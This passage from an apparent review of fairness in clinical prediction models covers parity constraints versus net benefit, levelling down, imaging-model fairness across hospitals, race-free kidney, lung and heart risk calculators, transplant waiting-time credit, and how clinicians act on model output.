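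They evaluated each model at the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, and assumed that a statin reduces everyone's risk by 27.5%. They compared groups defined by race and ethnicity, by sex, and by combinations of these. They also looked at people with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis.

| Training method | AUROC | Calibration | Net benefit with corrected thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
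| Ordinary training on everyone | Usually the highest | Risk somewhat overestimated | Baseline |
| A separate model for each group | Close to ordinary training in some groups, mainly large ones | Better in some groups | No better in any group |
| Penalty for differences in loss or AUROC | Usually much lower | Often better in some groups if based on AUROC | No better in any group |
| Extra weight on the group with the worst loss or AUROC | Lower, but least so if based on AUROC | Often better in some groups if based on AUROC | No better in any group |

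The last column gives the results after the researchers moved each cut-off to the score at which true risk equalled the guideline threshold. Some of the alternatives had a slightly higher net benefit than ordinary training before this correction, but none did in any group afterwards. The apparent advantage had come from better calibration near the threshold, which a clinic can get more simply by recalibrating an ordinary model.

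A second experiment penalised violations of equalized odds at different strengths. Mild penalties improved calibration and had little or no effect on net benefit, which may have risen slightly at the 20% threshold. Strong penalties made error rates nearly equal but also pushed everyone's score towards the average, making scores too high for low-risk people and too low for high-risk people. In an extreme case, if average risk were 6% and every score fell between 5% and 7%, a clinic with a 7.5% threshold would treat nobody, and sensitivity would be zero in every group.

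Strong penalties clearly reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the loss, but error rates then varied between groups at least as much as under ordinary training. A clinic using these models would therefore have to choose between equal error rates and good treatment decisions.

These findings are strong evidence against equalized odds penalties for a treatment like statins, where a clinic can treat everyone above the threshold. They are less informative about services with limited places, or about outcomes that doctors record less reliably in some groups, because the study assumed that neither problem was present.

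Developers can also train a model to improve decisions, as measured by net benefit. Net benefit counts patients on either side of a threshold, so it changes in jumps, while standard training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) introduces a smooth approximation that a model can be trained on directly. The approximation rewards correct decisions at a chosen threshold and contains no parity term.

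### Chest X-rays and new hospitals

Zhang's team found similar results in medical images. They tested nine methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, with models that predicted whether a scan was clear or showed a collapsed lung or a fracture. No method performed better for the worst-off group than simple balanced sampling. Three methods achieved equalized odds when the penalty was strong enough, but AUROC and calibration were then worse in every group.

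The labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, may have been part of the problem. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had classed as showing no abnormality and agreed with that classification for only 64.1% of them. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. The models also did worst for older patients. A penalty that equalises error rates measured against such labels may leave the real error rates unequal.

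Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had more success in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from a Boston hospital. For detecting an enlarged heart, the rate of missed cases in ordinary models differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some methods, including GroupDRO and adversarial training, closed this gap while keeping AUROC similar.

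The two results are compatible because Yang's team tried to equalise only the error most likely to delay care, which is easier than equalising both error rates, and searched a large set of models for the best combinations of parity and AUROC. Among models that identified clear scans, smaller gaps in error rates also came with larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85 between the two when the researchers grouped patients by age.

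The improvement also did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, models that were fairer in Boston were also fairer elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere (−0.50). Of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

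For example, one model trained at Stanford wrongly cleared ill men and women at about the same rate on Stanford's X-rays. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, which opened a gap between them.

A hospital buying a model therefore can't rely on the developer's parity figures and needs to test the model on its own patients. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models whose internal calculations contained the least information about patients' demographic groups led to smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than choosing models with the smallest gap in Boston.

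### Equal because the model rarely raises an alarm

A model can have excellent parity figures and still be almost useless. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem et al., 2026) compared several methods for predicting deaths in intensive care, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. One method, reweighting, gave some patients more influence during training. The resulting model had a false positive rate close to zero in every ethnic, gender and insurance group, and its accuracy and AUROC were high.

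However, its median sensitivity was only about 15% to 45%, depending on the ethnic group, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the other methods. It had few false alarms because it rarely predicted death. Accuracy did not reflect this because only 494 of the 4,400 test stays ended in death, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been 89% accurate.

The researchers also tried a gentler method, retraining only the last part of the model on a sample with equal numbers of patients from every combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance. This lowered the false positive rate for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, from about 31% to 23%. Sensitivity stayed around 80% or higher across insurance groups.

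Averages for whole ethnic groups still hid differences within them. Sensitivity was 80.5% for Black patients overall, 94% for Black women on Medicare and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 40% figure is weak evidence by itself because it comes from only five deaths, two of which the model predicted. The evidence is better for patients recorded as "other" ethnicity, among whom four larger subgroups had false positive rates between 21% and 37%. A developer who equalised rates only across ethnic groups could leave gaps like these in place.

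### Why parity leads to levelling down

The lottery in group A is an example of levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the way developers enforce parity makes this likely. A parity criterion requires groups to have the same rate but doesn't specify the rate. Sensitivity of 90% in both groups satisfies equal opportunity, and so does 50%. Developers then choose the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing the classification of patients near the threshold reduces accuracy least, because their classification was uncertain anyway, and every group has such patients. The usual solution is therefore to flag more borderline patients in the worse-served group and fewer in the better-served one.

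Their main example is an imaginary lung cancer model that misses more cases in Black patients than in white patients. The developer first reclassifies borderline Black patients as high risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. The developer stops when further false alarms would be unacceptable, but some of the gap remains. The developer could close it by reclassifying some white patients from high risk to low risk, but the model would then miss more cancers in white patients without helping any Black patient.

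To see whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both toolkits achieved parity partly by improving the rate for the worse-served group and partly by lowering it for the better-served group. The data concerned income and credit, not health, and the researchers accept that these tests alone could not show whether the losses were necessary. They note that a developer who reports only the gap between groups, as is standard, would not notice such losses.

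They propose minimum rates instead. A developer might require sensitivity of at least 80% in every group and let it be higher where possible. This prevents the second step in the lung cancer example, but raising sensitivity can require more needless treatments than the threshold justifies, as it did in group B. A minimum rate avoids levelling down only if the extra false alarms do less harm than the missed cases would have done. Better data or a new test could raise sensitivity without adding false alarms.

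### Equality, priority and total benefit

Whether levelling down is ever acceptable depends on what makes a distribution of benefits fair. Suppose a clinic can choose among three models for two groups of equal size. The table shows each model's benefit per 1,000 patients, in a common unit.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Model Y | 45 | 30 | 37.5 | 15 |
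| Model Z | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

A strict egalitarian, who cares only about equality, chooses model Z. The best argument for this view is that being treated worse than others is wrong in itself. If a hospital's model regularly misses cancer in one group but not another, members of the first group have a complaint that improving the average does not resolve. Inequality can also cause stigma and resentment. The usual reply, called the levelling down objection, is that model Z is worse than model Y for both groups, so it is hard to say who benefits from the equality. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the example of achieving equality in public housing by abolishing it. Most egalitarians avoid the objection by valuing welfare as well as equality, and would reject model Z.

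Someone who follows maximin, the rule of putting the worst-off first, chooses model Y. Maximin never requires a loss that helps nobody, and it is attractive in medicine because the patients whom a model serves worst often have the worst health to begin with. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, prefer it to narrowing the gap when the worse-served group is large or faces serious harm from the model's errors. But maximin ignores the size of everyone else's losses. If the clinic had only models X and Y, and Y's benefit to group 2 were 20.1 instead of 30, maximin would still require choosing Y, even though group 1 would lose 15 and group 2 would gain only 0.1. A milder view, prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for the worse-off but not absolute priority.

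Someone who wants the greatest total benefit chooses model X. They count every prevented stroke equally, whoever would have had it, and don't sacrifice a large gain for a small one. But they can therefore accept a widening gap between a healthy group and a sick one. Ordinary training has a similar weakness. Unless its patients' outcomes are much harder to predict, a group that makes up 4% of the data contributes only about 4% of the average loss, so a model can do badly for that group and still do well overall.

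In many clinics, the last two views need not conflict. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest using whichever model benefits each group most. Here, using model X for group 1 and model Y for group 2 gives benefits of 60 and 30. Both the total benefit and the benefit to the worse-off group are then as high as these models allow. Only a strict egalitarian would still prefer model Z. This approach works only if there is enough treatment for everyone who qualifies, and if patients and regulators accept different models for different groups.

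### When parity constraints help

Parity constraints are easier to justify when places are scarce. If a care management programme can take only 100 people, admitting more from one group means admitting fewer from another, so lowering the better-served group's rate gives someone else a place. A constraint can still allocate places badly if the people it brings in would benefit less than those it displaces.

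Constraints can also correct for a biased label when there is outside evidence of the bias. In the earlier example of hidden cases, an equal opportunity constraint would change nothing, because measured sensitivity was already 80% in both groups. Demographic parity would require the clinic to flag more people in the group whose cases doctors had recorded less often. That would help if the model's scores ranked hidden cases above healthy people and the groups really were equally ill.

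A third use is to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, such as signs of a patient's age or race that have no medical bearing on the diagnosis. Training the model to ignore them can narrow the gap with little loss of AUROC, as it did in Boston. But the same method can do harm when the characteristic matters medically. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a model should use the patient's sex.

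When the training data include too few patients from some group, adding data may work better than imposing a parity constraint. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used artificial images to fill gaps in the training data. A more recent study, *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, reports that artificial X-rays improved both. This approach aims to improve the model for the underserved group without making it worse for others, though the images are only as realistic as the generator can make them.

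Some gaps in error rates do not need correcting. Hoche and colleagues recommend considering how large a gap is, how many patients it affects and how much harm the errors do. They developed this advice while working on a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. The model's label for circulatory failure depended partly on low blood pressure, but doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high in some neurological patients, so the label was unreliable for them. Equalising error rates in such a case would only make the model match an unreliable label more evenly across groups. The developers would do better to find another way to define circulatory failure in those patients.

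## Race in risk calculators: from changed predictions to changed care

Several of the best-known calculators in American medicine used to depend on the patient's race. The equation for kidney function multiplied Black patients' results by a fixed factor. Lung function tests compared patients with a norm for their own race, and the heart risk equations had separate versions for Black and White people. Since 2021, medical bodies have endorsed race-free replacements for all three.

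These changes altered the scores of millions of people, in some cases on a known date. Researchers can therefore study whether the new scores changed decisions, referrals and transplants, which is rarely possible with the parity methods that developers test on old data.

### The dispute over race as an input

People who want to keep race in calculators usually argue first that it improves accuracy. If a disease is more common in one group than its members' other risk factors suggest, a model that omits race will underestimate their risk, and some of them will miss screening or treatment. Supporters mostly accept that race is a social category, but argue that it can still stand in for causes that calculators seldom measure, such as exposure to racism, and that it can correct for unequal data quality, as it did with family history of colorectal cancer.

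Opponents regard race as a poor stand-in for the causes of health differences. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, which discusses calculators used in the Veterans Health Administration, points out that the race terms in lung equations were not designed to measure structural racism. Childhood exposure to pollution and poor nutrition are more plausible causes of the differences in lung function. Opponents also worry that a race term encourages doctors to see social differences as biological ones. Another objection is practical. In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen describes having to ask patients their race, or guess it, because the heart calculator required an answer.

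Good evidence supports the accuracy argument, but the evidence gets weaker further along the care pathway. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 Californians who had had surgery for colorectal cancer. Their models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, so that doctors could follow high-risk patients more closely. The table compares a model that excludes race with one that includes it, at a risk threshold of 5%. Standardised net benefit is net benefit as a percentage of the maximum possible.

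| Group | Recurrences missed, without race → with race | False positive rate, without → with | Standardised net benefit, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 |

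Adding race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group and made the scores much better calibrated for Black patients. Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving race out may worsen disparities. But the model with race also produced more false alarms in those groups, and for Black patients these slightly outweighed the extra recurrences it caught. For Hispanic patients, following everyone closely would have had a net benefit of 67.5, higher than either model. These differences in net benefit are small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them, so it is safest to conclude that adding race clearly improved accuracy but may not have improved net benefit.

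### Different scores, mostly the same decisions

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They built race-blind versions of three established American models that used race. For lung cancer, for example, they calculated each person's risk four times, as if the person were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian in turn, and averaged the results, giving more weight to the groups in which that person's other characteristics were common.

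The race-blind scores were badly miscalibrated. They underestimated Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. However, leaving race out of the scores changed very few decisions.

| | Heart disease and stroke | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Statin | Preventive drug | CT scan |
| Risk threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2.0% |
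| People who get the same decision with or without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit of the race-blind model, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit from using race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

One reason the gains are so small is that a wrong score matters only if it puts someone on the wrong side of the treatment threshold. If a man's true risk of heart disease is 30% and the race-blind model puts it at 20%, the error is large, but he should get a statin either way.

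The other reason is that the people whose decisions do change gain little from the change on average. Coots and colleagues count the benefit of treating someone who would develop the disease as 1, and the drawbacks of treating anyone as the threshold, t. (Their net benefit is the usual one multiplied by 1 − t, which makes little difference at thresholds this low.) Treating a person whose true risk is r is therefore worth r − t on average, which is zero at the threshold and small near it. With a threshold of 7.5%, a woman with a true risk of 8.5% and a race-blind score of 7% would wrongly go without a statin, but her expected loss is only 0.01, one hundredth of the benefit of treating someone who would develop the disease.

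Together, the two reasons explain the numbers. For heart disease, 2% of people get a different decision. If their true risks are one percentage point from the threshold on average, the gain is 0.02 × 0.01, or 2 per 10,000. The same calculation implies an average distance of about a third of a percentage point for lung cancer and about a sixth for breast cancer.

Population averages hide larger gains in some groups. Across the three diseases, the largest gain in any racial or ethnic group was 17 per 10,000. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that a race-blind model based on age and body mass index estimated a 1% risk for Asian Americans whose true risk was about 2%. With a screening threshold of 1.5%, 16% of Asian Americans would get a different decision if the model used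 race, compared with 3% of Black Americans. If a screening test costs $100 in money and inconvenience, using race was worth nearly $8 per Asian American and almost nothing per Black or Hispanic American.

All these estimates assume that the models with race are correct and that the threshold is the point at which patients should be indifferent between treatment and no treatment. The second assumption is doubtful for statins, because there is trial evidence of benefit at risks as low as 3%. If the threshold is too high, the calculation understates the loss from errors near it. For example, if the true point of indifference is 3%, a Black patient at 8% risk whose race-blind score falls just below 7.5% loses 0.05 by going without a statin, ten times the loss that the calculation assumes.

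### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

Scarcity has the same effect. When a service has too few places, capacity determines the threshold, and people just below it may benefit greatly from treatment.

Coots and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that only people with a heart risk score above 12%, about the top quarter, can get a statin, even though anyone above 7.5% would benefit. Using race in the model would then raise net benefit among Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, on top of the 533 per 10,000 that the race-blind model would achieve. A Black patient with a true risk of 14% but a race-blind score of 11% would not get a statin, and would lose a net benefit of 0.065 (14% minus 7.5%). Using race would also change the decision for more people than it would at a 7.5% cutoff, because more people have scores near 12%.

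Part of that 80 comes from other patients, though. Suppose the Black patient at 14% takes the place of a White patient whose race-blind score was 13% but whose true risk is 11%. The Black patient gains 0.065 and the White patient loses 0.035, so the population gains 0.03. The swap still makes better use of the place, and in this example it also directs help to the group at higher risk. But the benefit to Black patients overstates the benefit to everyone, much as the benefit to the most deprived areas did when a health service with few lung scans favoured them.

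American states faced this choice during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many used race in their rules for allocating scarce treatments. The 12% cut-off is only an illustration, because statins are cheap and plentiful. Kidneys for transplant are scarce, and the evidence on them comes from actual patients.

### A urinary infection calculator for young children

When a decision can't wait for long-term outcomes, researchers sometimes estimate benefit with a decision tree, which lists each choice, its possible results and how good or bad each result would be. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for UTICalc, a calculator for feverish children aged 2 to 23 months who might have a urinary tract infection.

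Children this young cannot provide a urine sample on request, so getting one quickly means passing a catheter into the bladder. UTICalc therefore has one model for deciding whether to use a catheter and another for deciding whether to start antibiotics. The first estimates the risk of infection from facts such as the child's age, sex and temperature, and UTICalc recommends a catheter if that risk is at least 2%. The second adds the results of the urine test, and UTICalc recommends antibiotics if the risk is then at least 5%.

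The 2018 version of both models included whether the child was Black. In 2022 the developers replaced race with how long the fever had lasted and whether the child had a previous urinary infection. Anderson and colleagues compared the versions on test data and found that the gap in sensitivity between Black children and other children fell from 44 percentage points to 14, a large improvement in equal opportunity. Many recommendations also changed.

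| Catheter recommendation | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from no to yes | 27 | 8 |
| Changed from yes to no | 7 | 35 |
| Stayed the same | 78 | 137 |
| Total | 112 | 180 |

About 30% of Black children and 24% of other children got a different recommendation, a far larger share than in the three adult models. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall catheterisation rate fell only from 59% to 56%. Expected utility, the average value of the results on a scale from 0 to 1, also barely changed, from 0.9504 with the old version to 0.9499 with the new one.

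Anderson and colleagues conclude that the revision made predictions fairer without making outcomes fairer, but their data are too weak to settle whether outcomes became fairer. The gap in expected utility between the groups shrank by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068. The change was not statistically significant, but with only 292 children, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The paper also reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 for the change, which is hard to reconcile with the lack of significance. Contrary to what a reader might expect, Black children had slightly higher expected utility than other children under both versions, by the paper's formula.

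The measure of utility is a bigger problem. Anderson and colleagues built it from hospital prices: $900 for an emergency visit without a catheter, $1,300 for one with a catheter, $23.67 for the procedure, about $4 for antibiotics and another $900 if the child has to return. It gives no separate weight to pain or to the damage an untreated infection might do. On those prices alone, a catheter would pay for itself only if the child were more likely than not to have an infection. The researchers therefore transformed the costs with a curve, which they adjusted so that using a catheter and not using one were equally good choices at a 2% chance of infection.

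Because the method treats the two choices as equally good at a 2% risk, children close to 2% have little to gain or lose from a changed recommendation, as with adults close to a statin threshold. The method itself therefore produced some of the stability in expected utility. The calculation also relied on the models' own predicted risks, and nobody followed the children to see how they fared. UTICalc is good evidence that equal opportunity can improve a lot while estimated benefit barely changes, but only weak evidence that the children's health stayed the same.

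### Kidney equations and specialist care

Doctors judge kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. An equation turns the creatinine level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower eGFR means worse function. The 1999 equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 21%, and its 2009 successor by 16%. Researchers justified these increases with the belief that Black people have more muscle, which produces creatinine.

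In the United States, patients who are not yet on dialysis start accruing waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR is 20 or less. The 2009 equation raised an eGFR of 18 to 20.9 if the patient was recorded as Black, so that patient did not qualify. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the cut-off sooner when the calculation left out race.

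A new eGFR equation without race appeared in 2021. Stanford's hospitals adopted it that December, and the laboratory system applied it without doctors having to do anything differently. In *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) studied the change using the records of 547,194 adults. Black patients' eGFR values were 10% lower on average than under the 2009 equation, and 18% of their measurements moved to a more severe stage of kidney disease.

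Referrals to kidney specialists did not rise. After the change, doctors referred an estimated 34 of every 10,000 Black patients per quarter, compared with 38 predicted from earlier trends. Specialist visits were 188 per 10,000, compared with a predicted 189.

Several things could explain this. More than half of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, where a referral is seldom urgent. Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure. The median wait to see a specialist after referral also grew from 32 days in 2019 to 100 in 2023, although adjusting for that wait did not change the result.

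The study could have missed a moderate effect because only 5% of the patients were Black. The plausible range for the change in their referrals runs from a 43% fall to a 23% rise, which rules out a dramatic increase at Stanford. Cusick and colleagues cite earlier research in which Black patients already received more specialist kidney care than White patients, so a shortage of referrals may not have been the main cause of their worse outcomes.

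### Giving back waiting time for a transplant

The national transplant network barred race-based kidney equations from 27 July 2022 (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*). From 5 January 2023, it also required transplant centres to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the race term, and to credit them with the lost waiting time.

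Time on the list largely determines who gets a kidney from a deceased donor, so a corrected estimate of kidney function can directly affect a candidate's priority. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues measured this effect using national data on 181,314 candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that centres credited 21,119 candidates with a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.0. The rate then gradually fell, but at the same pace as for everyone else, so the relative gain lasted.

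That gain was probably not fully offset by fewer transplants for other candidates. Black candidates made up 31% of the list, so if the number of transplants had been fixed, an extra 5.3 per 1,000 for them would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 for others. The estimated change for others was a fall of 0.6, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the overall transplant rate grew during the study. Some individuals probably did wait longer because a credited patient moved ahead of them, which an average would not show.

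This is the best evidence so far that correcting a race-based equation can change care. The study compared periods before and after the policy, so other changes at the same time may have contributed, but they would have had to affect Black candidates and not the rest. It also measured transplants, and the researchers have not yet reported whether people lived longer. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the credited patients had received a kidney. White patients still had the highest transplant rate.

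Many Black patients got no credit for waiting time. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports a separate analysis by Jesse Schold, who found that centres had modified 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year, and that this share varied widely between centres. Some of the remaining candidates had lost no waiting time, while others probably had but could not prove it.

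In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) traced what happened to 274 Black patients at a large Chicago transplant centre whom the national system had flagged as possibly eligible for credit.

| Result of the review | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| No qualifying laboratory result on file | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
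| Removed from the list | 26 |
| Died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained an average of 2.7 years toward the usual wait of three to five years. To qualify, a patient needed a blood test from before dialysis that the centre could find. Patients whose tests were in another clinic's records, or who first learned of their disease when their kidneys failed, had nothing to submit. The remedy therefore worked best for people who had already had regular care. Obayemi and colleagues suggest giving patients navigators to help them find old results, and requiring centres to document their searches.

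### Lung equations and who gains from them

A lower estimate of kidney function usually helped Black patients get care. A lower lung function result can help or harm them, depending on who uses it.

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast. Laboratories compare the result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height and, until recently, the same race. Because the expected values were lower for Black people, a Black patient who blew out the same amount of air as a White patient could be classed as having healthier lungs. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single race-neutral standard, GLI Global. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* notes that adjusting for race had not improved predictions of clinical events, so the usual argument that including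 race makes predictions more accurate is weak here.

The new race-neutral standard for lung function tests reclassifies many patients. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that it raised the disease severity rating for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of White patients. In *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, 39% of Black children went from a normal to a reduced result on one common measure.

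James Diao and colleagues projected the national consequences in 2024, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2024) summarised them. Annual disability payments from the Department of Veterans Affairs would rise by $1.1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $524 million for White veterans. But another 754,000 Black people would be disqualified from firefighting, while 1.27 million more White people would become eligible. Lung function also affects some cancer treatment, including the dose of chemotherapy and access to a bone marrow transplant, so a worse result could either qualify a patient for a treatment or rule it out.

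These figures come from recalculating old test results, and they assume that every institution adopts the new standard and keeps its cut-offs. Madhusoodanan reports in *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* that the Department of Veterans Affairs disputed the estimates and expected a smaller effect. The thoracic society also cannot enforce its recommendation. Most American states judge workers' compensation claims by a guide from the American Medical Association. When Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Assessments of Lung Function* appeared, that guide still recommended race-based equations, though its next update was due to drop them. A hospital could therefore judge a worker's lungs impaired while the compensation board judged them normal from the same test result.

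Even inside the hospital, the change is incomplete. *From Recommendation to Reality*, a 2026 commentary, notes that tests of lung volume and of how well gas passes into the blood still use norms derived only from European populations. It also cites a survey in which most clinicians supported the new equations, but only half could correctly answer questions about how the equations would change patients' results.

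### The heart equations in the 2026 guideline

The PREVENT equations, which clinicians now use for statin decisions, omit race. Nolen, in Undark, welcomes the change and suggests that the science became more accurate once race was removed.

PREVENT may well be more accurate than the old equations, but its developers did more than drop race. They used data on about 6 million people, whereas the old equations relied on studies that had enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. They also added kidney function and let clinicians include a postcode-based measure of deprivation. Any of these changes could improve accuracy. The guideline also lowered its treatment thresholds, so any change in who takes a statin will have several causes. The guideline came out only in March 2026, so it will be years before anyone can compare heart attacks under the old and new rules.

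Removing race from a calculator can move Black patients towards care or away from it. The race term in the kidney equation made Black patients look healthier than they were, so removing it moved them towards care. In the heart model that Coots and colleagues studied, including race raised the average risk estimate for Black people, so removing it would have moved some of them away from a statin. Anyone deciding whether to remove race has to know whether the term raises or lowers each group's score, and whether a higher score leads to a benefit or the loss of one.

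### Measuring what race stands in for

A calculator that uses a direct measure of the relevant cause may not need race. UTICalc's developers replaced race with two facts about the child's illness. To estimate kidney function, laboratories can measure cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. This option is useful because the race-free creatinine equation also has errors. Cusick and colleagues cite validation data in which it underestimated measured kidney function in Black patients and overestimated it in others, which is a drawback when a doctor needs the true figure to set a drug dose.

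Supporters of the race-free equation can point to research, reported by the medical news outlet AJMC, that compared the risk of kidney failure in Black and non-Black people with the same eGFR. The five-year risk differed by 1.4 percentage points with the race-based equation and by 0.37 with the race-free one. An equation can therefore be better for identifying who needs a specialist even if it estimates kidney filtration less accurately. Khor and colleagues are concerned that evening out the risk at each level of eGFR could draw attention away from the reasons why more Black patients develop kidney failure.

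Better measurements do not always remove the need to include race in a model. In the diabetes study, the race-blind model remained miscalibrated after the researchers added family history, waist size, income, insurance and access to food. Those variables did not account for Asian Americans' higher risk of diabetes at a given weight.

Coots and colleagues argue that when everyone above the threshold can have treatment, the gain from using race may be too small to justify it if it reduces patients' trust. That is reasonable for statins or breast cancer drugs, but harder to defend to the 16% of Asian Americans whose diabetes screening depends on whether race is used. The argument is weakest for scarce treatments, where mistakes near the cut-off are more harmful. The case for using race depends on a trustworthy label in every setting.

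Risk calculators cannot close some of the largest gaps in health outcomes. Black women in the United States develop breast cancer less often than White women, yet their death rate from it is 40% higher. Most of the explanation lies in what happens after women develop the disease, which even a perfect prediction of who will get it, with or without race, would not capture.

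## How clinicians respond to the model's output

When Stanford's hospitals adopted the race-free kidney equation, Black patients' results changed automatically, but doctors did not refer more of them to specialists. Most clinical models likewise give a score or a suggestion to a person, who then decides what to do. Patients are therefore affected by the combined error rates of the clinician and the model, which can differ between groups even when the model's own error rates are equal.

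### Accepting and overriding advice

Suppose a model flags a share s of the sick patients in a group. Clinicians treat a share a of the sick patients with a flag. They also treat a share u of the sick patients without one, because they notice the illness themselves. Then

joint sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Suppose that in each of two groups, the model's sensitivity is 80% and clinicians catch 30% of the cases it misses. If they act on 90% of the correct flags in group 1 and 70% in group 2, joint sensitivity is 78% in group 1 and 62% in group 2. A better model could not close this gap by itself, because even if it flagged every sick patient in group 2, clinicians would still treat only 70% of them.

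Overriding the model helps when clinicians reject mainly incorrect flags. If they dismiss one group's flags more often, whether or not the flags are correct, that group gets fewer unnecessary treatments but also fewer necessary ones.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* cites a finding by Sittig and colleagues that clinicians were more likely to accept alerts about patients who were over 65, took at least five medications or had at least five chronic conditions. This may be good judgement, since such patients are often at higher risk. But patients who have had little care have fewer recorded conditions and prescriptions, so the same habit could lead clinicians to dismiss more alerts about them.

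### Diagnosing skin disease on light and dark skin

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when doctors use a model that is about equally accurate for two groups. The study recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians and used 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases. Most showed one of eight diseases, including eczema, Lyme disease and secondary syphilis.

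For each photograph, the doctor typed up to three diagnoses. If the model suggested something else, the doctor could make the suggestion the leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it. The website then showed the correct answer.

The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of two versions of the model. The first was an ordinary image classifier with an accuracy of 47% across all the photographs. On the eight main diseases, its accuracy was 58% for dark skin and 56% for light skin. The researchers made the second version by replacing 65% of the wrong answers with correct ones, to imitate a better future system. Its accuracy was 84% overall and, on the main diseases, 82% for dark skin and 84% for light skin.

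Without help, dermatologists listed the correct disease for 38% of photographs and primary care physicians for 19%. Across all the doctors, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin.

On the eight main diseases, the weaker version of the model raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians. With the stronger version, primary care physicians were four percentage points more accurate than dermatologists working without it.

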